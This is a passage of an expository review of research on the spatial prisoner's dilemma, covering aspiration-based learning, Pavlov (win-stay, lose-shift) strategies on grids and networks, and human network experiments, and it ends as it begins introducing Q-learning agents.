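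At A = 0.6, a cooperator on a straight edge between cooperators and defectors has three cooperating neighbours, so it is satisfied and keeps cooperating. The defector opposite has only one cooperating neighbour, so it is dissatisfied and can copy the higher-scoring cooperator. This gives cooperators an advantage they lack under ordinary imitation, because satisfied cooperators don't compare themselves with defectors. At A = 0.8, cooperators lose this advantage because even one defecting neighbour makes them dissatisfied. When A is 2 or more, no agent is satisfied, so the rule becomes ordinary imitation and cooperators survive only if T is below 1.05.

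A two-by-two block of cooperators can take over the grid, depending on the agents' standard of satisfaction, A. Each cooperator in the block averages a payoff of 0.5, and each defector next to the block averages T/4, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If A is no higher than T/4, everyone at the border is satisfied and the block stays as it is. If A is between T/4 and 0.5, only the defectors are dissatisfied, and the block grows until cooperators dominate. If A is above 0.5, the block disappears.

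Liu and colleagues also tried a pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbouring agents take the same action but ignores larger patterns. Its results were close to those of the simulations at low aspirations but less accurate at aspirations above 0.5, where more agents are dissatisfied and keep imitating.

Neighbourhood size was not varied, but the payoffs suggest that it would matter. On a straight edge between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator with four neighbours faces one defector and averages 0.75, while a cooperator with eight neighbours faces three defectors and averages 0.625. An edge cooperator with an aspiration of 0.7 would therefore be satisfied in the smaller neighbourhood but not in the larger one.

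According to Liu and colleagues, Chen and Wang found in 2008 that agents who simply switch when dissatisfied also cooperated most with a moderate standard, if the temptation to defect was small. These agents played on a small-world network, a grid-like network with some long-distance links.

### When aspirations rise with success

The success at moderate aspirations depends on A staying fixed. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, kept the same payoffs and copying rule on a 100 by 100 grid, but let each agent's aspiration move 1% of the way towards its latest payoff each round. They ran each setting 20 times for 100,000 rounds.

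At a starting aspiration of 0.25 or below, measured per neighbour as before, little changed and about half the agents cooperated. At a starting aspiration of 0.6, cooperators hardly survived, whatever the temptation, T. A fixed aspiration of 0.6 had produced almost full cooperation when T was below 1.2.

The strangest results came from moving aspirations that started at 0.4, because raising the temptation to defect (T) above 1.6 increased cooperation. Cooperators almost disappeared when T was below 1.6, but more than 20% of agents cooperated when it was above. Aspirations fixed at 0.4 instead gave about 70% cooperation up to T = 1.6 and much less above it.

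At T = 1.2, cooperators occupy most of the grid after 100 rounds but have almost disappeared after 200. An agent that starts with an aspiration of 0.4 and is surrounded by cooperators receives an average of 1 per neighbour, so its aspiration passes 0.75 after about 87 rounds. From then on, a single defecting neighbour is enough to make it dissatisfied. It may then copy that defector, which lowers the payoffs of its other neighbours, whose aspirations have also risen.

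Full cooperation would still be stable if no defectors were left. But an agent with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours averages 0.3 if it defects and 0.25 if it cooperates. Both are below 0.4, so it keeps changing its action. Its neighbours' payoffs then fluctuate, their aspirations rise above the lower payoff, and they start changing their actions too. When T is at least 1.6, the same agent averages at least 0.4 by defecting, so it is satisfied from the start, and the grid settles before aspirations rise far enough to cause a collapse.

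Shi and colleagues also varied the starting proportion of cooperators at T = 1.2. Cooperators could survive only if they made up more than 95% of agents at the start, and they survived in every run only above 99%. The starting proportion matters because a random arrangement with more than about 5% defectors almost certainly contains at least one of these restless agents.

### When the network makes no difference

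Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* that the network doesn't affect which action is more common among agents who respond only slightly to their payoffs. This seems to conflict with the results so far, in which the arrangement of neighbours made a large difference.

In their model, one random agent at a time compares its average payoff π with its aspiration A and switches with probability g(β(A − π)). The function g can be any that rises with dissatisfaction and is above zero when its argument is zero. The number β measures how strongly payoffs affect behaviour, and the proof assumes weak selection, so β must be close to zero. Cooperation is then the more common action if

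R + S > T + P

When β = 0, every agent switches at random, regardless of payoff. In the long run, each agent cooperates half the time and neighbours' actions are unrelated, so an agent on any network meets cooperators half the time. It earns (R + S)/2 on average when it cooperates and (T + P)/2 when it defects. When β is slightly above zero, agents spend a little longer in whichever action has the higher average. The aspiration level does not affect this comparison because it affects both actions equally.

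No prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, because T is above R and P is above S. The theorem therefore implies that fewer than half of the agents cooperate, on any network. Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 on random networks, regular networks and networks with a few very well-connected agents. On all three, cooperation passed one half at R = 6, where R exceeds T and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

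The proof covers networks with links of unequal strength, as long as every agent has a neighbour and none plays against itself. Agents may also have different aspirations and different functions g. Earlier proofs covered only networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, though one of them, in *Individualised aspiration dynamics* (Wu and Zhou, 2018), already allowed agents to have different aspirations.

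But aspirations must not depend on the agent's current action. If defectors aspire to more than cooperators do, the condition becomes

R + S > T + P − 2(aspiration when defecting − aspiration when cooperating)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is favoured if defectors' aspiration level is higher than cooperators' by at least slightly more than 1.5. This threshold is again the same for every network.

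### Why the grid models disagree

The simulations by Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.01. If g is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and A is 2, an agent switches with probability 50.5% after receiving a payoff of 0 and 49.3% after receiving a payoff of 5. With R = 3, the resulting cooperation ratio is about 0.498. Defection is therefore more common, as the theorem predicts, but only slightly, because payoffs barely affect whether these agents switch.

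This is also why the network has almost no effect on the cooperation ratio. For reinforcement agents, position in the network mattered through K, the covariance between an agent's p and the cooperation around it. Among agents that switch almost at random, the corresponding covariance is close to zero, and any effect it has on the ratio is even smaller.

Copying, by contrast, makes neighbours alike even when payoffs have no influence, so the network matters to imitators under weak selection too, as with the rule b/c > k. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on all 112 connected networks of six agents. Giving a single imitator a different decision function changed the payoff at which one action overtook the other. For aspiration-based agents, this payoff stayed the same even when all six agents had different functions. The theorem does not cover the win-stay-lose-learn rule,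 because its dissatisfied agents copy instead of switching.

The threshold rule does use switching, but at the opposite extreme, where β is infinitely large. With Fort and Viola's payoffs, R + S is 1 − τ and T + P is τ − 1, so under the condition for weak selection, most agents should defect at every temptation above 1. But on their grid, most agents cooperated at the lowest temptations when they had eight neighbours, though not when they had four. Neighbourhood size can therefore change which action is more common when agents respond this strongly.

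## Can Pavlov survive among competing strategies on a grid?

In the models so far, agents change their actions but keep their strategies. In evolutionary models, agents with high payoffs pass on their strategy, so a strategy can spread or die out. Most of these models test the two-player Pavlov, in which an agent remembers its last round with each partner and can treat partners differently. This version can survive if the payoff for cooperation is high enough, and it survives more easily on a grid. But when agents must take one action towards all their neighbours, other strategies usually displace Pavlov.

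Pavlov is a memory-one strategy, meaning its next action depends only on the last round. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) represents such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible last round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own action first). Pavlov is (1, 0, 0, 1), tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and an agent that always defects is (0, 0, 0, 0).

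In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund let strategies with any four probabilities compete in a population with no spatial structure. Players sometimes made mistakes, and random new strategies occasionally replaced existing ones. The most stable strategy to emerge was close to (1, 0, 0, 1).

### Correcting mistakes and exploiting cooperators

Suppose two players are cooperating and the first defects by mistake. The table shows what happens from that round on. The last row has no mistake, because the partner always defects.

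| Players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlov and Pavlov | DC | DD | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| Pavlov and a permanent cooperator | DC | DC | DC | DC |
| Pavlov and a permanent defector | CD | DD | CD | DD |

Two Pavlov players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake, because the partner's retaliation leaves both with the mutual-defection payoff, P, which makes both switch back to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating in turn until another mistake interrupts them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and one mistake per 100 moves, Pavlov players average 2.95 per round against each other, while tit-for-tat players average 2.25.

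If Pavlov defects by mistake against a permanent cooperator, it keeps defecting because it keeps receiving T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Permanent cooperators therefore earn less than Pavlov players and die out, which protects a Pavlov population from permanent defectors in the long run. In a tit-for-tat population, permanent cooperators do as well as everyone else if nobody makes mistakes, so their number can grow by chance until permanent defectors find enough victims to spread.

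Pavlov is weak against permanent defectors because it cooperates with them every second round. It averages (S + P)/2, or 0.5 with these payoffs, and the defector averages (T + P)/2, or 3.

The defector's 3 equals the reward for mutual cooperation, so without mistakes a permanent defector earns as much from Pavlov players as they earn from each other. With mistakes, the defector earns more, about 2.99 compared with 2.95. This fits Nowak and Sigmund's result, which Fort and Viola mention, that permanent defectors can invade Pavlov but not a slightly random variant of it. If the variant cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.9 instead of 1, two such players earn 2.94 from each other, while the defector earns only 2.88 from them.

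### How much cooperation must be worth

In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) worked out when evolution selects Pavlov in a large population without a network. In each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random individual. Mutations are rare, and pairs play indefinitely with occasional mistakes.

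Pavlov can resist permanent defectors only if

R > (T + P)/2

Otherwise a defector earns at least as much from a Pavlov player as Pavlov players earn from each other. In the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, these are the average payoffs per round when mistakes are very rare:

| | Against Pavlov | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Pavlov** | b − c | −c/2 |
| **Permanent defector** | b/2 | 0 |

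Pavlov resists invasion by permanent defectors if b − c exceeds b/2, so b/c must be above 2. But Pavlov must also become common. If half the population plays each strategy, Pavlov earns more only if (b − c) − c/2 exceeds b/2, so b/c must be above 3. Imhof and colleagues found that this is the threshold for evolution to select Pavlov over permanent defectors when payoffs have only a slight effect on fitness. The threshold rises to about 3.6 when the effect is strong.

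Adding tit-for-tat lowers the threshold to 2. Tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors, and Pavlov can then replace it. In the long run, tit-for-tat itself almost disappears. Imhof and colleagues also calculated what happens when generous tit-for-tat joins in, a version that forgives a defection with probability 0.1. These are the long-run shares in a population of 10,000 with c = 1:

| b | Defectors, without generous tit-for-tat | Pavlov, without it | Defectors, with generous tit-for-tat | Pavlov, with it | Generous tit-for-tat |
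|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 1% | 36% | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 6% | 30% | 2% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 97% | 3% | 94% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Pavlov wins when the benefit of cooperation is high, whether or not generous tit-for-tat is present, but when the benefit is low, generous tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation where Pavlov can't.

All this assumes that both partners move at the same time. Imhof and colleagues note that Pavlov no longer corrects mistakes if partners take turns. Each player then cooperates only if the last two moves were the same, so after a single mistaken defection, the two players' moves repeat the sequence defect, defect, cooperate.

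### Why clusters protect Pavlov

Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli compared a lattice with a randomly mixed population in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured populations* (1999), allowing any memory-one strategy, including probabilistic ones. On the lattice, cooperation was more common, strategies replaced each other less chaotically, and Pavlov and its more generous variants were very successful. They attribute this to clustering. When most of Pavlov's neighbours also play Pavlov, its losses to defectors matter less, and it benefits from correcting mistakes in every game within the cluster.

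The payoffs from Imhof and colleagues show how large this advantage can be. If b = 2.5, c = 1 and each pair plays many rounds before agents update their strategies, Pavlov earns more than permanent defection in a mixed population only when more than two thirds already play it. On a grid, each agent has eight neighbours and copies the strategy of the best-paid one. A Pavlov agent on a straight edge between the two strategies has five Pavlov neighbours and three defecting ones, so it earns 5 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 6. The defector opposite has three Pavlov neighbours and earns 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, so it switches to Pavlov. Even a three-by-three block of Pavlov agents can therefore spread through a population of defectors.

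The edge advances whenever b/c is above 13/7, or about 1.86. Permanent cooperators need a much higher ratio, 4, because they give the defectors opposite them the full benefit in every round.

Generosity makes Pavlov better at restoring cooperation with some other strategies. If Pavlov mistakenly defects against tit-for-tat, the pair cycles through DC, DD and CD and doesn't return to cooperation without another mistake. A generous Pavlov that cooperates with probability 0.2 after being exploited has that chance of ending the cycle each time it reaches CD, because tit-for-tat copies Pavlov's last move and cooperates in the next round.

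The drawback of generosity is that Pavlov then cooperates with permanent defectors in 56% of rounds instead of 50%. In a mixed population with b = 2.5, generous Pavlov would need a share of more than 83% to earn more than the defectors. On the grid, it still spreads, because it earns 5.83 at the straight edge of a cluster, compared with the defector's 4.17.

Fort and Sicardi report in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games* that the lattice results depend on the random numbers used in a run, so these results need some caution.

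### Evolution on a grid without a clear Pavlov winner

*Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) also let the four probabilities evolve, along with a fifth for the first move. Agents lived on a 32 by 32 grid with joined edges, and the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each update, agents played one round with each of their eight neighbours, and then a random fraction of agents died. In the spatial version, a neighbour's offspring filled each empty cell. In the mixed version, the parent could come from anywhere on the grid, but agents still played their neighbours.

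Cooperation evolved in both versions when deaths and mutations were rare, and it did so over a much wider range of rates in the spatial version. Above a critical mutation rate, defection evolved instead. Frequent deaths had the same effect because they leave partners less time together. If 1% of agents die per update, a pair lasts about 50 rounds on average.

The typical cooperative strategy on the grid was not Pavlov:

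| Last round | Pavlov cooperates with probability | Evolved strategy cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 0.989 |
| CD | 0 | 0.234 |
| DC | 0 | 0.318 |
| DD | 1 | 0.448 |

The evolved strategy differs most from Pavlov after mutual defection, when it returns to cooperation less readily. This limits its losses to permanent defectors. Permanent defectors would earn about 2.48 per round against it, compared with 3 against Pavlov, while two agents with the evolved strategy would earn about 2.83 against each other. This difference may be an adaptation to payoffs that leave Pavlov on the borderline.

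But the evolved strategy is an average over 80 runs and many generations, and some of its values may reflect chance more than selection. Iliopoulos and colleagues point out that when nearly everyone cooperates, agents rarely use their response to mutual defection, so that response drifts. Random values would average 0.5, not far from the evolved value of 0.448. Iliopoulos and colleagues also report that no strategy made up only of zeros and ones appeared among the survivors' ancestors. This is weak evidence against Pavlov, because mutations drew each probability from 32,768 possible values and would hardly ever have produced an exact 0 or 1.

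### What changes on other networks

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, derived the benefit-to-cost ratio above which agents cooperate more than half the time, for any network. Agents occasionally copy a neighbour's strategy, with a slight preference for those with higher payoffs, and very rarely try a random one. A network enters the result only through a number τ, the threshold for a game played once. For endlessly repeated games without mistakes, the thresholds are

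- (5τ + 1)/(τ + 5) if strategies respond only to the partner's last action, as tit-for-tat does
- (529τ + 239)/(239τ + 529) if they respond to both players' last actions, as Pavlov does

On a large random network where every agent has k neighbours, τ is approximately k, as in the rule b/c > k. When all N agents are linked to each other, τ is −(N − 1), and cooperation can't evolve in a game played once. The formulas give these thresholds:

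| Network | Game played once | Response to partner's action | Response to both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neighbours | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| 8 neighbours | 8 | 3.15 | 1.83 |
| 100 agents, all linked | none | 5.26 | 2.25 |

Local neighbourhoods still help, but much less once agents can remember both actions. Going from eight neighbours to a fully linked population raises the threshold only from 1.83 to 2.25.

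These thresholds describe a whole set of competing strategies and don't show how common Pavlov is among them. Mistakes also weaken the result and can reverse it. When strategies prescribe a definite action and respond to both players' actions, repetition helps cooperation at low error rates but harms it at high ones. When strategies respond only to the partner's last action, repetition has no effect on cooperation at any error rate above zero.

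Sun and colleagues also found that remembering more than one round lowers the threshold further if games last long enough. Evolution may therefore favour cooperation more strongly among strategies with a longer memory than Pavlov's.

### When Pavlov must treat all neighbours alike

Fort and Sicardi returned to agents with a single current action. They put the 16 memory-one strategies whose probabilities are all 0 or 1 on a 100 by 100 grid and averaged the results of 100 runs. An agent treats its neighbourhood as cooperating if most of its neighbours cooperate. After each round, it copies the strategy of the nearby agent with the highest payoff, much as greedy agents copy actions.

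Pavlov did not win in the prisoner's dilemma. With four neighbours and a 10% chance of error, either tit-for-tat or (0, 0, 1, 0) took over the whole grid. With eight neighbours and few errors, (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1) survived. Fort and Sicardi call (1, 0, 1, 1), which did well in several games, "Non-Tempted Pavlov" because it differs from Pavlov only in cooperating after it has exploited a cooperator. Pavlov won only in the game hero, where S is the highest payoff, and only with frequent errors.

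The payoffs can't explain Pavlov's failure. The main simulations used T = 1.333, R = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0, so (T + P)/2 is 0.92, below R. With these payoffs, Imhof and colleagues' conditions would favour Pavlov over permanent defectors, permanent cooperators and tit-for-tat in a large mixed population with separate games.

When agents must play the same action against all their neighbours, Pavlov can no longer correct mistakes, because it relies on the partner's retaliation to do so. If one agent in a field of Pavlov agents defects by mistake, each of its neighbours still has a cooperating majority around it and keeps cooperating, so the defecting agent continues to exploit them. Non-Tempted Pavlov would return to cooperation in the next round without any retaliation. Pavlov agents also can't single out a permanent defector for punishment, because they keep cooperating with it as long as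 most of their other neighbours cooperate.

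## Do people on networks behave like Pavlovian agents?

With a single partner, many people act roughly as the two-player Pavlov would. On a network, people who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours cooperated, but people who have just defected seldom go back to cooperating. Learners who know only their own payoffs can produce the same averages, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether people are Pavlovian. The experiments make it unlikely that people simply copy the neighbour with the highest payoff.

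### Pavlov with one partner

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, classified 70% of their players as Pavlovian and 30% as similar to generous tit-for-tat. Players used the same strategy whether partners moved together or took turns. As theory predicts, the Pavlovian players seemed to do better when partners moved together, and the others earned more when partners took turns. The players were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who played for money, according to Frozen Evolution's textbook page *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*.

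The classification depends on what players do after defecting against a cooperator. Pavlov defects again because it just received T, while tit-for-tat cooperates because its partner did. This test can't distinguish Pavlov from a permanent defector, which would also defect again, but only Pavlov returns to cooperation after mutual defection. According to Frozen Evolution, both groups nearly always followed their strategies in the other situations too. However, Wedekind and Milinski found that their Pavlovian players lost less to defectors than Pavlov would.

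A later experiment gave weaker support. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) had 48 students play 12 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They classified players by how often they cooperated after defecting against a cooperator. Those who cooperated at most a third of the time counted as Pavlovian, and those who cooperated at least two thirds of the time as similar to tit-for-tat. This gave 15 Pavlovian players, 7 similar to tit-for-tat and 26 with no defined strategy, including anyone who had been in this situation fewer than twice. After mutual defection, Pavlov should always cooperate and generous tit-for-tat should cooperate only a third of the time, but the first two groups did not differ significantly in how often they did so in data that also included a game of chicken.

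### Four experiments on networks

In the network experiments, each player chose one action per round to play against all neighbours, then saw the neighbours' actions and payoffs. Researchers measured the effect of the network by comparing games with fixed neighbours to games in which neighbours changed every round.

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues put 400 students on small grids, with fixed neighbours in 15 groups and changing ones in 10 (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010). Grujić, Fosco and colleagues used payoffs and neighbourhoods similar to Nowak and May's on one larger grid (*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, 2010). Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on a single network, comparing a grid with an irregular network in which some players had many more neighbours than others (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation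 when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012). Rand, Nowak and colleagues arranged players in rings, first in a laboratory and then online (*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, 2014).

| Experiment | Players | Neighbours | Payoffs | Rounds | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 per group | 4 | T, R, P, S = 40, 30, 10, 0 cents | 25 | Fell from 70% |
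| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 10, 7, 0, 0 cents | 47, later 58 | Fell from over 50% to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 10, 7, 0, 0 units | 51 | Fell from about 60% to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, irregular network | 604 | 2 to 16 | 10, 7, 0, 0 units | 51 | Almost the same as on the grid |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 per session | 2 | b/c = 6 | 50 | High and stable |
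| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 per session | 2, 4 or 6 | b/c = 2, 4 or 6 | 15 | Stable only when b/c was above the number of neighbours |

Fixed neighbours brought no lasting advantage in the first three experiments. Traulsen and colleagues found no significant difference between their two treatments, and cooperation started at about 70% in both. In the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, cooperation with changing neighbours stayed around 20%, about where it ended with fixed ones. The same people played with fixed neighbours first and then with changing ones, however, so experience may have influenced the result. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used the same order, but their comparison of the two networks doesn't have this problem.

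Rand and colleagues found that keeping the same neighbours clearly helped cooperation. In the laboratory, cooperation stayed high on the fixed ring but declined when positions changed every round. Online, it levelled off in the second half of the game if b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, k, and kept falling otherwise. Changing the neighbours removed the benefit online too.

### Why fixed neighbours helped in only one experiment

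Rand and colleagues explain the difference by the rule b/c > k, which comes from models of imitation. For games with other payoffs, they replace b/c by

Q = (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S)

The numerator is twice a player's average gain when a neighbour switches to cooperation, and the denominator is twice the player's average loss from cooperating. In a donation game, Q equals b/c.

Traulsen and colleagues' payoffs give Q = 3, which is less than the number of neighbours each player had, four. Grujić and colleagues' payoffs give Q = 5.67, and their players had eight neighbours. The rule also fits the results of *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, in which Suri and Watts (2011) found that five different network shapes made no significant difference to contributions in groups of 24. Rand and colleagues put the ratio in that study at 2.67, with five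 neighbours per player.

But the rule fails in the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues. Cooperation fell on both their grid and their irregular network, even though Q was also 5.67, above the four neighbours on the grid and the average of 3.13 on the irregular network. Rand and colleagues object that the experiment ran each network only once, which makes it hard to draw conclusions. A narrow margin between Q and the number of neighbours doesn't convincingly explain the result either, because players with two, three and four neighbours on the irregular network cooperated at statistically similar rates, although Q was nearly three times the number of neighbours for those with two. Payoffs and neighbourhood size can therefore explain the first two results, but not this one.

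Even where the rule b/c > k works, it doesn't show that people imitate, because reciprocity can lead to the same condition. Suppose a player and their neighbours each have k neighbours, and each neighbour cooperates with a probability equal to the share of their own neighbours who cooperated in the last round. By cooperating, the player loses c for each neighbour, or kc in total. Cooperating also raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating in the next round by 1/k, which brings the player an expected benefit of k × b/k = b. Counting only the next round, the player gains from cooperating if b > kc, or b/c > k. If neighbours respond less strongly, b/c has to be higher.

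### Moody conditional cooperation

A conditional cooperator is more likely to cooperate when others do. Grujić and colleagues found that the response also depends on what the player did last, and called the pattern moody conditional cooperation. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, a simple version is:

- after cooperating, cooperate again with probability r + mx
- after defecting, cooperate with probability q, whatever x is

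In their second run with fixed neighbours, players who had just cooperated cooperated again more than half the time if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated, and did so slightly less often when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found much the same behaviour on both of their networks.

This behaviour could explain why the network made so little difference. Take r = 0.4, m = 0.4 and q = 0.2, chosen only for illustration. In a large population without any structure, cooperation is steady when

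c = c(0.4 + 0.4c) + 0.2(1 − c)

which gives c = 0.293. If neighbours' actions had a correlation of 0.1, the steady level would be 0.308. Clustering therefore adds only 1.5 percentage points, because defectors don't respond to it and cooperators respond only moderately. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion from a model with cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, in which very different networks had the same level of cooperation as an unstructured population.

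Not everyone followed the pattern. Grujić and colleagues classified their 169 players as follows:

| Type | First run, fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours | Second run, fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Moody conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

They then simulated one population in which every agent followed the average moody rule and another in which agents were divided into the five types. For the two runs with fixed neighbours, final cooperation levels were 28% and 22% in the first population and 28% and 23% in the second. Although these averages were nearly identical, the single-rule model produced much too narrow a spread of earnings and too few agents who nearly always made the same choice.

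### Do people copy their best-paid neighbour?

At first, 62% of the decisions that Traulsen and colleagues recorded matched the rule of copying the best-paid neighbour, and this share rose over time. To account for the rest, they simulated agents who often chose at random instead of copying. With fixed neighbours, the simulated cooperation levels did not differ significantly from those in the experiment, and simulations with changing neighbours gave almost the same levels. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, also thought that such exploratory behaviour prevents cooperation from spreading between neighbours.

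With only two actions available, however, many decisions will match any rule by chance. Grujić and colleagues found that over 70% of actions in their experiment matched copying the best-paid neighbour. They then moved each player's whole sequence of actions to a random place on the grid and counted again. The share of matches was about as high, so there was no evidence of copying. In the questionnaire, none of their players described copying the best-paid neighbour either. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues likewise found that the payoff differences players saw around them did not predict their next action.

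Traulsen and colleagues found that players switched actions more often when a neighbour with the other action had earned much more. But the gap between the two payoffs is also larger when the player's own payoff is low, so some of these players may have switched because they were dissatisfied with what they had earned, as a Pavlovian agent would.

### Learning models that reproduce the pattern

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked which kind of learning could produce moody conditional cooperators. Each of their 1,000 agents follows the moody rule but has its own values of q, r and m, which change with experience. The stimulus s and the updates follow the aspiration model of Izquierdo and colleagues, with s calculated from the average payoff per neighbour and λ as the learning rate. If an agent defected in the previous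 round, its q rises by λ|s|(1 − q) after satisfying cooperation or disappointing defection, and falls by λ|s|q after disappointing cooperation or satisfying defection. If the agent cooperated in the previous round, r and m change by the same formulas instead.

The payoffs are T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, and the aspiration level is 0.5. When 30% of an agent's neighbours cooperate, it averages −0.05 by cooperating and 0.45 by defecting. Both averages are below the aspiration level, but cooperation falls much further short. Agents therefore mostly defect but never settle on it, for the same reason that reinforcement agents fluctuated around 0.180 earlier.

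Cooperation settled at about 30% on grids, on irregular networks and in a mixed population. Cimini and Sánchez also found values of q, r and m compatible with those fitted to the experiments. Six rival rules did worse. Four were forms of imitation based on payoffs, and one copied neighbours at random. Under these five, each run usually ended with a single set of values, which differed between runs unless everyone ended up defecting. The sixth, best response, in which agents adjust towards whatever would have earned the highest payoff in the last round, led to total defection.

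The aspiration level affected the outcome, as it did in the models without human data. When it was above R, about half the agents cooperated. When it was below P, the outcome depended on the network, which was not the case in the experiments. When aspirations adapted to payoffs, cooperation settled at about 20%.

Cimini and Sánchez describe the agreement with the experiments as qualitative. They compared their model only with average behaviour, because the data on individuals were too noisy. The model also can't explain why people respond to their neighbours, since the moody rule is built into it. The slope m starts between 0 and 1 and stays there, so more cooperating neighbours can never make a cooperator less cooperative. Because r and m follow the same formulas, any difference between them shrinks with every update, so agents never learn separately how strongly to respond to their neighbours.

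A simpler learner can produce the pattern without a built-in response. Take an agent with eight neighbours, the payoffs of Grujić and colleagues, an aspiration of 1 cent per neighbour and a learning rate of 0.5. It updates only its probability of cooperating, p, by the formulas of Izquierdo and colleagues. Suppose p was 0.5 for an agent that has just cooperated and 0.2 for one that has just defected, since defectors will usually have had a lower p:

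| Cooperating neighbours | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 24% |
| 4 | 57% | 16% |
| 8 | 67% | 10% |

Pavlovian agents look like moody conditional cooperators, although they know nothing about their neighbours' actions. An agent with many cooperating neighbours earns more, so it is more likely to repeat its last action, whether that was cooperation or defection. Ezaki and colleagues made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016), using aspiration learners that also lacked this information.

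### Own payoffs or neighbours' actions?

It is hard to tell from average behaviour whether people respond to their own payoffs or to their neighbours' actions, because a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and the number of cooperating neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that people consider their neighbours' actions but not their neighbours' payoffs. But their evidence is about payoff differences between neighbours, so people may still respond to their own payoffs.

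Some of the results are hard to explain by players' own payoffs alone. When Grujić and colleagues told players that their neighbours would be fixed again, cooperation rose from around 20% to 32% in the first round, before anyone had received a new payoff. With changing neighbours, moody conditional cooperators who had just cooperated became less likely to do so again when more neighbours had cooperated, the opposite of what happened with fixed neighbours. A Pavlovian agent would respond to a good payoff the same way in both cases, while a person who cooperates to influence the neighbours has no reason to do so if they are about to change. The evidence for this reversal is limited, though, because at 20% cooperation only about 1% of randomly formed neighbourhoods contain five or more cooperators out of eight.

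The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues supports the opposite answer. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed its individual decisions and concluded that players changed their actions in a consistent way in both treatments, one with fixed neighbours and one with changing neighbours. Different people played in each treatment, so experience with fixed neighbours couldn't have affected those with changing ones.

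But the same data don't fit Pavlov either. Under the pairwise or the threshold rule with a standard between P and R, a defector surrounded by defectors always switches and a cooperator surrounded by cooperators never does. In the groups with fixed neighbours, such defectors switched 25% of the time and such cooperators 28%, although the second figure comes from only 45 decisions. Slow learning could explain why most dissatisfied defectors kept defecting, but not why so many cooperators gave up the reward for mutual cooperation, unless they aspired to more than R.

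Experimenters could test this more directly by adding the same amount to every payoff partway through an experiment. Players who respond only to their neighbours' actions should carry on as before, while those with a fixed aspiration should become more likely to repeat their last action.

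## Do artificial learners respond to neighbourhoods in the same way?

Two artificial learners that play each other repeatedly can learn Pavlov without being programmed to. On grids and networks, learners of the same type mostly defect, and in the most detailed study cooperation peaked at three or four neighbours. Language models also respond to their neighbours, but the wording of their instructions often matters more than the network.

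### A value for each situation

Q-learning is a standard method in machine learning. An agent under the reinforcement rule has a single probability of cooperating. A Q-learner instead has a table with one row for each situation it can recognise, and each row holds a value for cooperating and a value for defecting. The value, Q, estimates the total reward that will follow from the action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the higher value, but with a small probability ε it acts at random. It then updates the value of the action it took:

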